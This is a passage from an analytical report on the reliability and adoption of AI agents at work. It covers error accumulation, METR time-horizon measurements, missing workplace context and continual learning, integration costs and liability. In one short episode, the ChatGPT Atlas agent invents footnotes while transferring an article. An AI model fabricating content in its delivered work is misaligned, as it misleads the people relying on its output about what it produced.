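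| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to a single-step benchmark, but it would make tasks about ten times as long feasible. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of n steps when pⁿ = 0.5. Solving for n gives ln(0.5) / ln(p), or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) when errors are rare. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

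An agent can gain as much by catching its mistakes as by making fewer. If it goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors before moving on, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind. Its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

Models have got better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model, and found the later one much more likely to change its approach after a mistake instead of repeating it. The Center for AI Safety also tried to correct errors in its freelance tests, by adding a critic agent that opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but a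 critic can't flag faults it doesn't recognise.

### How METR measures time horizons

It's hard to count the steps in real work because a step can be anything from a keystroke to a finished chapter, so METR's time horizons use human working time instead. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

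Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, had reached tasks of about one working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

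The recent horizons are much less certain than the early ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with uncertainty about human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

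METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people who set the times knew little about each project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fit the pⁿ model reasonably well if each minute of human work counts as a step. On this model, an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute, so its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. Ord calls that length the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, and it equals the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half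 of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

With a half-life h, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

To find the longest task the agent completes with probability s, set S(t) equal to s and solve for t:

t = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5).

For s = 0.8, this gives 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, a task three times as long as the 80% horizon would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. For s = 0.99, the formula gives 0.0145 × h, or about a seventieth of h.

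The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last two columns give the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching the same length.

| Success rate required | Share of 50% horizon | Longest task | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 13 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
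| 90% | 1/7 | 6 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 35 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 66 months | 34 months |

An agent that completes week-long tasks half the time would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour.

### Does the risk stay constant?

Real agents do worse at high reliability than the half-life model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where the model predicts about three times. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits the data better. Hamilton used the curve

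S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the scale and k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. With k = 1 the risk is constant and the curve is the half-life model. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which would mean that agents are most likely to fail early on. At k = 0.6 the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so the agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on two-minute tasks. But METR's own curve fits the data slightly better still, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher than Hamilton's does.

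METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If faulty tests made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

Hamilton's curve may also misrepresent what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life would predict 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%, for the longer ones. The risk of failure seems to fall with time, even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

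*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between these possibilities, but that repeated runs of the same task can, given certain assumptions. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data found no clear case where the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older data, including o3 and GPT-5, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. In the newer data, the answer depended on whether METR had measured or estimated how long the tasks take people. The assumptions are also hard to check, since one of them is that a long task behaves like a short one that simply continues. A rising risk could mean that errors lead to further errors, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

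*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by having models repeat one simple operation. Each model received a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn it had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and later steps are no harder than earlier ones, yet accuracy per step fell as the run went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, and larger models were affected too. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem.

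For models with this weakness, pⁿ is too optimistic because p falls after the first error. The agents of late 2026 reason before they act, so the effect is probably smaller for them, though a finding about adding up numbers may not apply to managing a project.

People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, but more slowly. Ord notes that the people METR hired succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. If their risk of failure had been constant, their success rate would have halved every hour and a half, falling to 0.4% at twelve hours. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The figures also combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline in the same way as combining the two kinds of task.

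### The same tasks fail again and again

A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half. METR found that GPT-5 fell between the two. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of the tasks.

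The same pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's estimate that the task length at which four runs in a row have a 50% chance of all succeeding is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon for a single run. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, it would be four times shorter under the half-life model, because four successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a four-hour task.

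Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks the agent can't do, and less from bad luck along the way. Running the agent again won't help with those tasks. But an employer who knows which tasks the agent does reliably can automate them before its average success rate reaches 99%. Identifying them takes more than a handful of trials, because an agent with an 80% success rate on a task still has about a one-in-four chance of passing six trials in a row.

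An agent may also succeed on one task and fail on a near copy. *FDE-GYM* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on improving a simulated customer's software, with several variants of each scenario. The variants share the same customer and systems but differ in some important facts, such as which company rule is out of date. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 matches an expert's solution. For a leading model, the best and worst scores within a scenario typically differed by 0.34 to 0.44. A firm that tested an agent on one such job would have learned little about how it would perform on the next.

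Rabanser and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) measured agents' consistency directly, as well as how well they handle small changes to a task and how predictably they fail. They concluded that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### When longer work is not harder

The strongest evidence against the whole approach comes from the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of past freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the original freelancers had taken and compared the success rates of agents tested up to July 2026. Success did not fall as the projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Under the half-life model, an agent that completes 16% of ten-hour projects should complete under 3% (0.16 × 0.16) of twenty-hour projects and practically none that take forty hours.

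The center's explanation is that human time is a poor measure of difficulty once the work is varied enough. The agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Even within METR's narrower range of tasks, difficulty does not rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

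The result does not rule out that errors accumulate within a single kind of work. Long projects may contain more of the programming and digital art that agents do well, which could hide a decline within each category. The best agent had completed only 38 projects, too few to measure such declines well. A better test would be to stop the same project at several points and check how often the agent was still on course, as Zhao suggests.

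But the freelance failures look different from those in the pⁿ model. An agent that can't model a ring's prongs properly will fail whether the job takes two hours or twenty, and checking its arithmetic won't help. Misunderstanding the brief has the same effect, since that one error at the start is enough to ruin the job.

A small change to the half-life formula allows for this. Let f be the share of tasks the agent fails whatever their length:

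S(t) = (1 − f) × (1/2)^(t/h).

Here f is the share of tasks an agent fails regardless of their length, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With a half-life of 40 hours and f = 0, the 80% horizon is 13 hours. With f = 19%, it falls to 43 minutes, and with f above 20%, the agent can't reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks.

This may help explain a large discrepancy at OpenAI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its staff's work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible. Even so, an agent that often failed for reasons unrelated to task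 length would produce this kind of difference.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. By the definition used here, the tasks that needed intervention count as augmentation. They also suggest that agents could complete long tasks if a person or a good error-catching mechanism corrected them at the right moment.

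### Sudden gains, then slow ones

Where errors do accumulate step by step, steady progress produces a sudden change in usefulness. An agent with an error rate of 3% per step finishes a 100-step job 5% of the time, and few employers would use it. At 0.3%, it finishes 74% of the time. If error rates fall as fast as METR's horizons have recently grown, that tenfold reduction takes about a year. An employer who found an agent useless and waited two years to try again could miss the whole change.

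Going from 74% to 99% requires the error rate to fall another thirtyfold, to 0.01% per step, which would take nearly a year and a half more at the same pace. Each further "nine", such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take another year. Whether an employer needs that reliability depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer whose tests catch bad patches can use an agent that succeeds three times out of four. With a 99% success rate, a company that pays 10,000 invoices a month without checking them would make 100 wrong payments a month.

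Accumulating errors therefore explain part of the gap between contest performance and automation. That part should close soon in software and similar work, and perhaps two or three years later in jobs that need at least 99% reliability. Failures unrelated to task length could last longer, because a lower error rate per step won't give an agent an ability it lacks.

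## What do models not know about the workplaces they enter?

An agent that is able to do every step of a job can still produce the wrong thing because it doesn't know something that everyone in the office knows. The missing fact may be in a file or inbox the agent wasn't given access to, or it may be tacit knowledge, which people in a workplace use but have never written down. A new employee would pick up most of this within weeks, but an agent may be unable to learn on the job in this way, which researchers call continual learning.

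### One vague request, two newcomers

At a hypothetical firm that services hotel kitchens, the sales manager asks a newcomer on Tuesday to "sort out the Marlow Hotel renewal by Friday". The newcomer could be an employee who started this month or an AI agent.

| What the request leaves out | How the employee finds out | How the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's price and terms | Opens the customer's file | Opens the file, if someone has given it access |
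| A discount the manager promised by phone | Mentions the quote to the manager, who remembers | Asks the manager, if it suspects that something is missing |
| The hotel's owner reacts badly to a price rise unless somebody calls first | Hears it from a colleague at the next desk | Learns it only if someone thinks to tell it |
| "Sort out" means a draft for approval, not a quote sent to the hotel | Gets it wrong once and remembers | Saves a note after the first mistake and rereads it next time |

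On Tuesday, a new employee and an AI agent have equally little information about the workplace. By Friday the employee has learned more, partly because colleagues volunteer information the employee wouldn't have thought to ask for. By the tenth renewal the employee needs no help, but an agent without a memory starts with no more information than it had for the first.

Developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. During a session the model can also use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. When the session ends, that text is gone unless the scaffold saves some of it.

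### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Ilya Sutskever, considers this the fundamental problem. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he thought large companies had failed to transform their work with AI because it was hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, not because their managers were too conservative.

Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building AI tools for his podcast. The tasks, such as tidying transcripts, picking clips to post and drafting essays, were short and involved only language, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. A human editor might start out no better, but Patel's editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience liked. He could give a model that kind of feedback only by rewriting its instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each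 student after the first mistake and handing the next one written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes became.

Models did improve within a session. Once Patel had rewritten the first few paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions for the next ones became useful, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Automatic summaries preserved only part of what a model had learned. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo a hard-won improvement to a program because the summary of the earlier work had left out the reason for the change.

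Patel concluded from this that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even if companies had kept collecting data about office tasks. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release partial versions of this ability within a year, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

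The December essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that developers pay for environments in which models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The first claim is too strong, because a developer who teaches a model Excel once has taught every copy of it, which could be cheaper than having each copy learn separately. The argument works better for a single firm's habits, because no developer can train a model on the Marlow Hotel renewal in advance.

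### Longer contexts, notes and further training

One reply is that a model doesn't need new weights if its context window can hold enough text. ByteDance's research group Seed tested this in *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours and receive feedback along the way. Claude Opus 4.8 ran with a context window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. The larger window added 5.8 points on a 100-point scale after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, although both versions could keep notes in files.

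The same researchers checked whether agents learned during a run or just had more chances to get lucky. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, scored 36.1, so the agent was using its experience. Newer models also learned faster. On tasks where all models started at about the same level, the gain in the first two hours doubled roughly every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

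That is evidence against Patel's claim that models are stuck with the abilities they start with, but the agents got frequent, detailed feedback that offices rarely provide. A sales manager might comment on two drafts of a quote, but not on hundreds. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours and got a score for each component of its work. Only 27 of the versions noticeably raised its best score.

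In a comment on the June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Models are worse at judging their own results and need many more examples, but he sees both as shrinking differences of degree. For Patel's podcast tasks, he expected that further training on examples plus a little reinforcement learning would already work, and that companies hadn't yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. Agents in 2025 could not match a software engineer given three hours, and three hours is too short for on-the-job learning to explain much of the difference.

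Another commenter, who had worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expected developers to reach continual learning more crudely, by retraining a model every week, and eventually every day, on data that includes its recent work. The commenter gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because they expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

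Adding material to a scaffold can also make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages, and checks whether they can still do the earlier tasks. Some leading agents got worse at tasks they had already solved, although the models had not changed. A firm that gives its agent every manual and database it owns could make the agent less reliable at the work it already does.

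### Learning a board game

Epoch AI designed a benchmark, EBR-bench, to isolate learning from experience. Models play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. Epoch tells them that only the last fifth of their games will count, and lets them write notes for later games.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games. All three stayed far below an experienced player who had reached 20 of the 21 objectives. Careless play in the game causes "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards and shortens each day. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play, and the two models did not learn to take less.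 The models also tried few of the possible starting decks, even though the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. With an expert's written advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

The results changed quickly when GPT-6 Astra was released in September. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen in *EBR-bench update* (2026). The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card, because finding one trick is a poor test of general learning.

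To test whether a model learns, Epoch AI compares its score after eight practice games with its score without practice, since a model can also score high by playing well from the start. In the summer, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, practice added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting and two or three to the scores of other leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The best models now score higher on average than the median player in a trial of 13 people with varying experience of the game.

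An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI chose not to make the agents clean up their notes, because keeping useful notes is part of what it wants to measure. Its tests of longer contexts also gave mixed results. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher when it could fill most of its context window before summarising, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower.

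Tests on other unfamiliar games show a similar change. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that passed a level without learning which of their actions had worked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

These gains are the partial progress Patel had predicted for 2026, and they came from models taking better notes. But a game of *Earthborne Rangers* takes a person two to four hours, and its rules don't change between attempts. Nobody had yet shown that an agent could spend six months in an office and understand it as well as a colleague does.

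### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In February 2026, Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks at Epoch AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The failures had different causes.

Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. It had the paper describing the model and the original site to copy from. The page it built worked, but its predictions were badly wrong. The request included almost everything Claude Code needed, so it failed because it lacked the ability to do the task.

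Ho needs about two hours to publish an article on the newsletter platform Substack and on Epoch AI's own website. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, had to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack. The agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes and put them in the wrong place, and these errors didn't come from a lack of context either.

Only the third task fits Patel's argument. Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from survey results that Ho supplied, using earlier articles as a guide to style. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. It fixed some faults but introduced others, and he would have preferred to start from scratch. Ho thought that, in many ways, weak data analysis, poor charts and limited knowledge of his preferences held the model back more than its prose did. He gave AI an even chance of managing the website by late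 2027, the transfer to both Substack and the website by mid-2028, and the article by about the end of 2028. In the larger Epoch Automation Reports that followed, models given as much background information as a new employee still fell short.

### What happens when nobody states the rules

FDE-Gym, the benchmark of simulated customers, measures more precisely how much missing information hurts an agent's performance. Yang and colleagues adapted its 20 scenarios from real projects in which a supplier's engineer works inside a customer's organisation. The agent can read the customer's documents and question simulated staff, whose knowledge and misconceptions the designers scripted.

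In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company wants an AI success story for the November board meeting. The vice president asks for a daily summary email and a chat box called "Ask your wells", and rules out any change to the system that classifies drilling downtime. But that system is costing the company money. It wrongly attributes some of the downtime to the contractor, who disputes at least one item every month, and each dispute holds up the whole month's credit. An agent that builds only what the vice president asked for improves nothing important. To help, it has to find the relevant rule in the contract, confirm its reading with the cost engineer and get approval from someone who is away that week.

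The researchers gave the models each scenario in four versions that differed only in the instructions. Scores run from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (an expert's solution), minus a penalty for taking up the staff's time.

| What the instruction contains | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem, the rules and the scoring | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| The problem only | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
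| A vague request | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| The customer's original request, possibly misdirected | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Leaving out the rules lowered the three models' scores by 0.28 points on average. Making the request vague and then misdirected lowered them by only another 0.04, which is within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues had expected agents to fail mainly by solving the wrong problem. They suggest that an agent that has to search for the rules anyway also discovers what the customer needs.

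The agents did not know they would be penalized for asking questions, and that penalty accounts for part of the 0.28. With the original requests, the leading models asked 10 to 12 questions per task. In practice, an employee who answers a dozen questions has done some of the agent's work.

Models often fell short even after finding the information. In 73 cases, one of the three models obtained every key fact that the staff held, but its system delivered at least 80% of the expert's improvement in only 27 of those cases, before any charge for questions. Even with complete context, many of these projects would therefore have remained unfinished.

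The benchmark probably makes unwritten knowledge look easier to get than it is. Each simulated employee has an answer ready for an agent that asks about the right subject under the right conditions. A real colleague may not realise that the hotel owner's temper matters, or may be unable to explain how they know a customer is about to leave. The results also lack a human comparison, which the researchers are still collecting. Each run lasts at most two and a half hours, too short to show how much an agent would learn in a month.

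### What organisations would have to supply

Better models could notice missing information sooner, ask fewer and better questions, and learn from far fewer corrections. But no model can look up a promise that a manager made by phone and never recorded. Someone in the organisation has to write it down, record the call or answer the model's question.

Firms seem to have automated first where the context a model needs was already written down. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) classified how people and businesses used Claude in November 2025. Among businesses that connect Claude to their software, where automated use dominates, 46% of the traffic was for computing and mathematical tasks, and fixing software errors made up about a tenth. Software projects usually keep their code, tests and history of changes as text that an agent can read. In the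 chat application, 52% of conversations were augmentation rather than automation, mostly because people went back and forth with the model, which let them add context they had left out. Missing context is only one possible reason for this pattern, because models are also best at software work.

Recording more would require experienced staff to spend time explaining what they know, and documents go out of date. Privacy is a firmer limit. An inbox that shows why a customer gets a discount may also contain a colleague's medical certificate, and a law firm can't let an agent use one client's secrets when advising that client's competitor. European data-protection law also restricts reusing personal data for a new purpose.

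These limits affect training a model more than giving it notes to search. A firm can lock a file, restrict it to one team or delete it. It is much harder to make a trained model forget one customer's details or to stop it from revealing them to the wrong employee. Firms may therefore choose searchable notes even where training would teach the model more.

Confidentiality also weakens the most dramatic part of Patel's forecast. He expects that once models can learn on the job, copies working in every occupation will combine what they learn, so that one AI in effect learns every job at once. General skills could spread this way, but much of what an agent learned in one workplace would have to stay there, because a firm is unlikely to let its supplier share its pricing, its customers' habits or the workarounds that give it an advantage.

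If models keep getting better at learning from experience as fast as they did in 2026, this part of the gap could narrow within a few years, starting with firms that already keep good records. It will last longer where knowledge is unwritten or confidential, because each organisation has to decide what to record and whom to trust with it.

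## Why do organisations hold back AI that works?

An agent can have the skill and background knowledge to do a job and still go unused. The firm has to connect the agent to its systems and rearrange work around it, and someone has to pay for any costly mistakes it makes. AI companies see this as a threat to their business. Peck notes that Anthropic's filing to go public lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" among the obstacles to its growth.

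### Four stages with separate speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such obstacles to make AI's large effects unfold over decades, as they argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent methods with new abilities, such as language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms start using the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws change to suit the products.

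A different factor limits the speed of each stage. Product development is slow when a system has to learn from real use and its errors can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough before companies could put it on more roads. Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits. Reorganisation often requires many parties to agree. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

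Speeding up one stage does little to shorten the others. Suppose invention takes three years, product development four, adoption five and reorganisation ten, for a total of 22 years. If AI made invention instantaneous, the total would still be 19 years. Real stages overlap, so this sum is too simple, but it shows why the two authors care less than most people about how fast models improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the lag in AI adoption to safety, because testers can't easily foresee how a complex model will fail. Their best evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what a person will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind modern chatbots. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum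 LessWrong, rejects their "normal" label for AI but accepts that it spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

The theory predicts slow effects even if ability rises quickly, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against it. The same prediction also makes the theory hard to test early. In 2026, AI that needs 30 years to spread could look much the same as AI that is about to spread suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help.

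### What factories did with electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but productivity in American factories rose little for nearly 40 years. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else. Keeping old equipment that still ran was often sensible, because it was too valuable to scrap. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to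 reach half.

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production, build lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the whole floor. Workers had more freedom in how they worked, so firms also had to hire and train people differently.

Many companies in 2026 were still at the stage of the single large motor, having given their staff a chatbot but left their procedures unchanged. At a private dinner that Peck attended, one human-resources executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had achieved. Others thought entire workflows might need to be redesigned.

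Redesigning work costs money before it pays off, so productivity statistics first understate the benefit and later overstate it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern, the productivity J-curve, in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year, or $100,000 per employee. It takes five people off their usual work for two years to build new procedures around AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million a year, and measured productivity drops to $95,000 per employee. The new procedures are valuable, but accountants and statisticians don't record them as an investment. In the third year they raise sales to $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, although it is only 10% above its original level.

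Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, by the end of 2017, American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than in the official figures, because those figures left out some investment connected with computer hardware and software.

The J-curve could explain the weak productivity effects that executives reported in early 2026, but so could wasted money. A firm that has spent $10 million on AI without seeing any benefit may be building a better way of working, or it may have bought licences that nobody uses, and only later results can show which.

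### What integration costs

Suppose a hospital group wants an agent to check and pay its suppliers' invoices, and the agent already does this well in a demonstration. The table lists the remaining work.

| Cost | What the hospital group has to do | Would a better agent reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Find the contracts, delivery notes and price lists, and decide which of them the agent may read | Partly. It could search messy files but couldn't give itself permission |
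| Old software | Connect the agent to an accounts system designed long before AI agents existed | Largely, if it could use the same screens as the staff |
| Security review | Check what the agent might leak, or what a fraudster might trick it into paying | Partly. It might be harder to trick but could do more damage |
| Retraining | Teach staff to give it instructions and recognise its errors | Partly |
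| Changed procedures | Decide who approves large payments and who deals with an angry supplier | Very little |

Some of the work of integrating AI still takes skilled people, even for AI companies. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses like personalised advice about pesticides. OpenAI would have less reason to send them if integration needed only a better model.

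In the computer vision study that Brookings summarised, 36% of US jobs outside farming included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% included one that was worth the cost of adapting a system to do it. Even a firm with more than a million workers would have been too small to justify automating the last 15% of its vision work.

General models have since removed much of that expense, but one point from the study still applies. If computing prices fall faster than the cost of data and staff, data and staff become the main expense, and cheaper models make less and less difference to the total.

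Executives do face pressure to adopt AI. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruiting firm, told Peck that some companies were replacing 20–30% of their leadership teams because they couldn't adapt to AI. The figure calls for some caution because Christian's firm makes money by finding replacements.

### Who pays when an AI errs?

The best-known ruling on this concerns a small sum. In November 2022 a passenger asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It said the passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

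Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it is hard to dispute the reasoning that a firm using software to answer customers can't avoid the consequences by blaming the software. The firm may try to recover the money from its supplier, but only as far as their contract allows.

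Banks have tried to make customers bear the losses caused by AI agents that customers bring themselves. Wells Fargo changed its terms in November 2026 to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase also makes customers bear such losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

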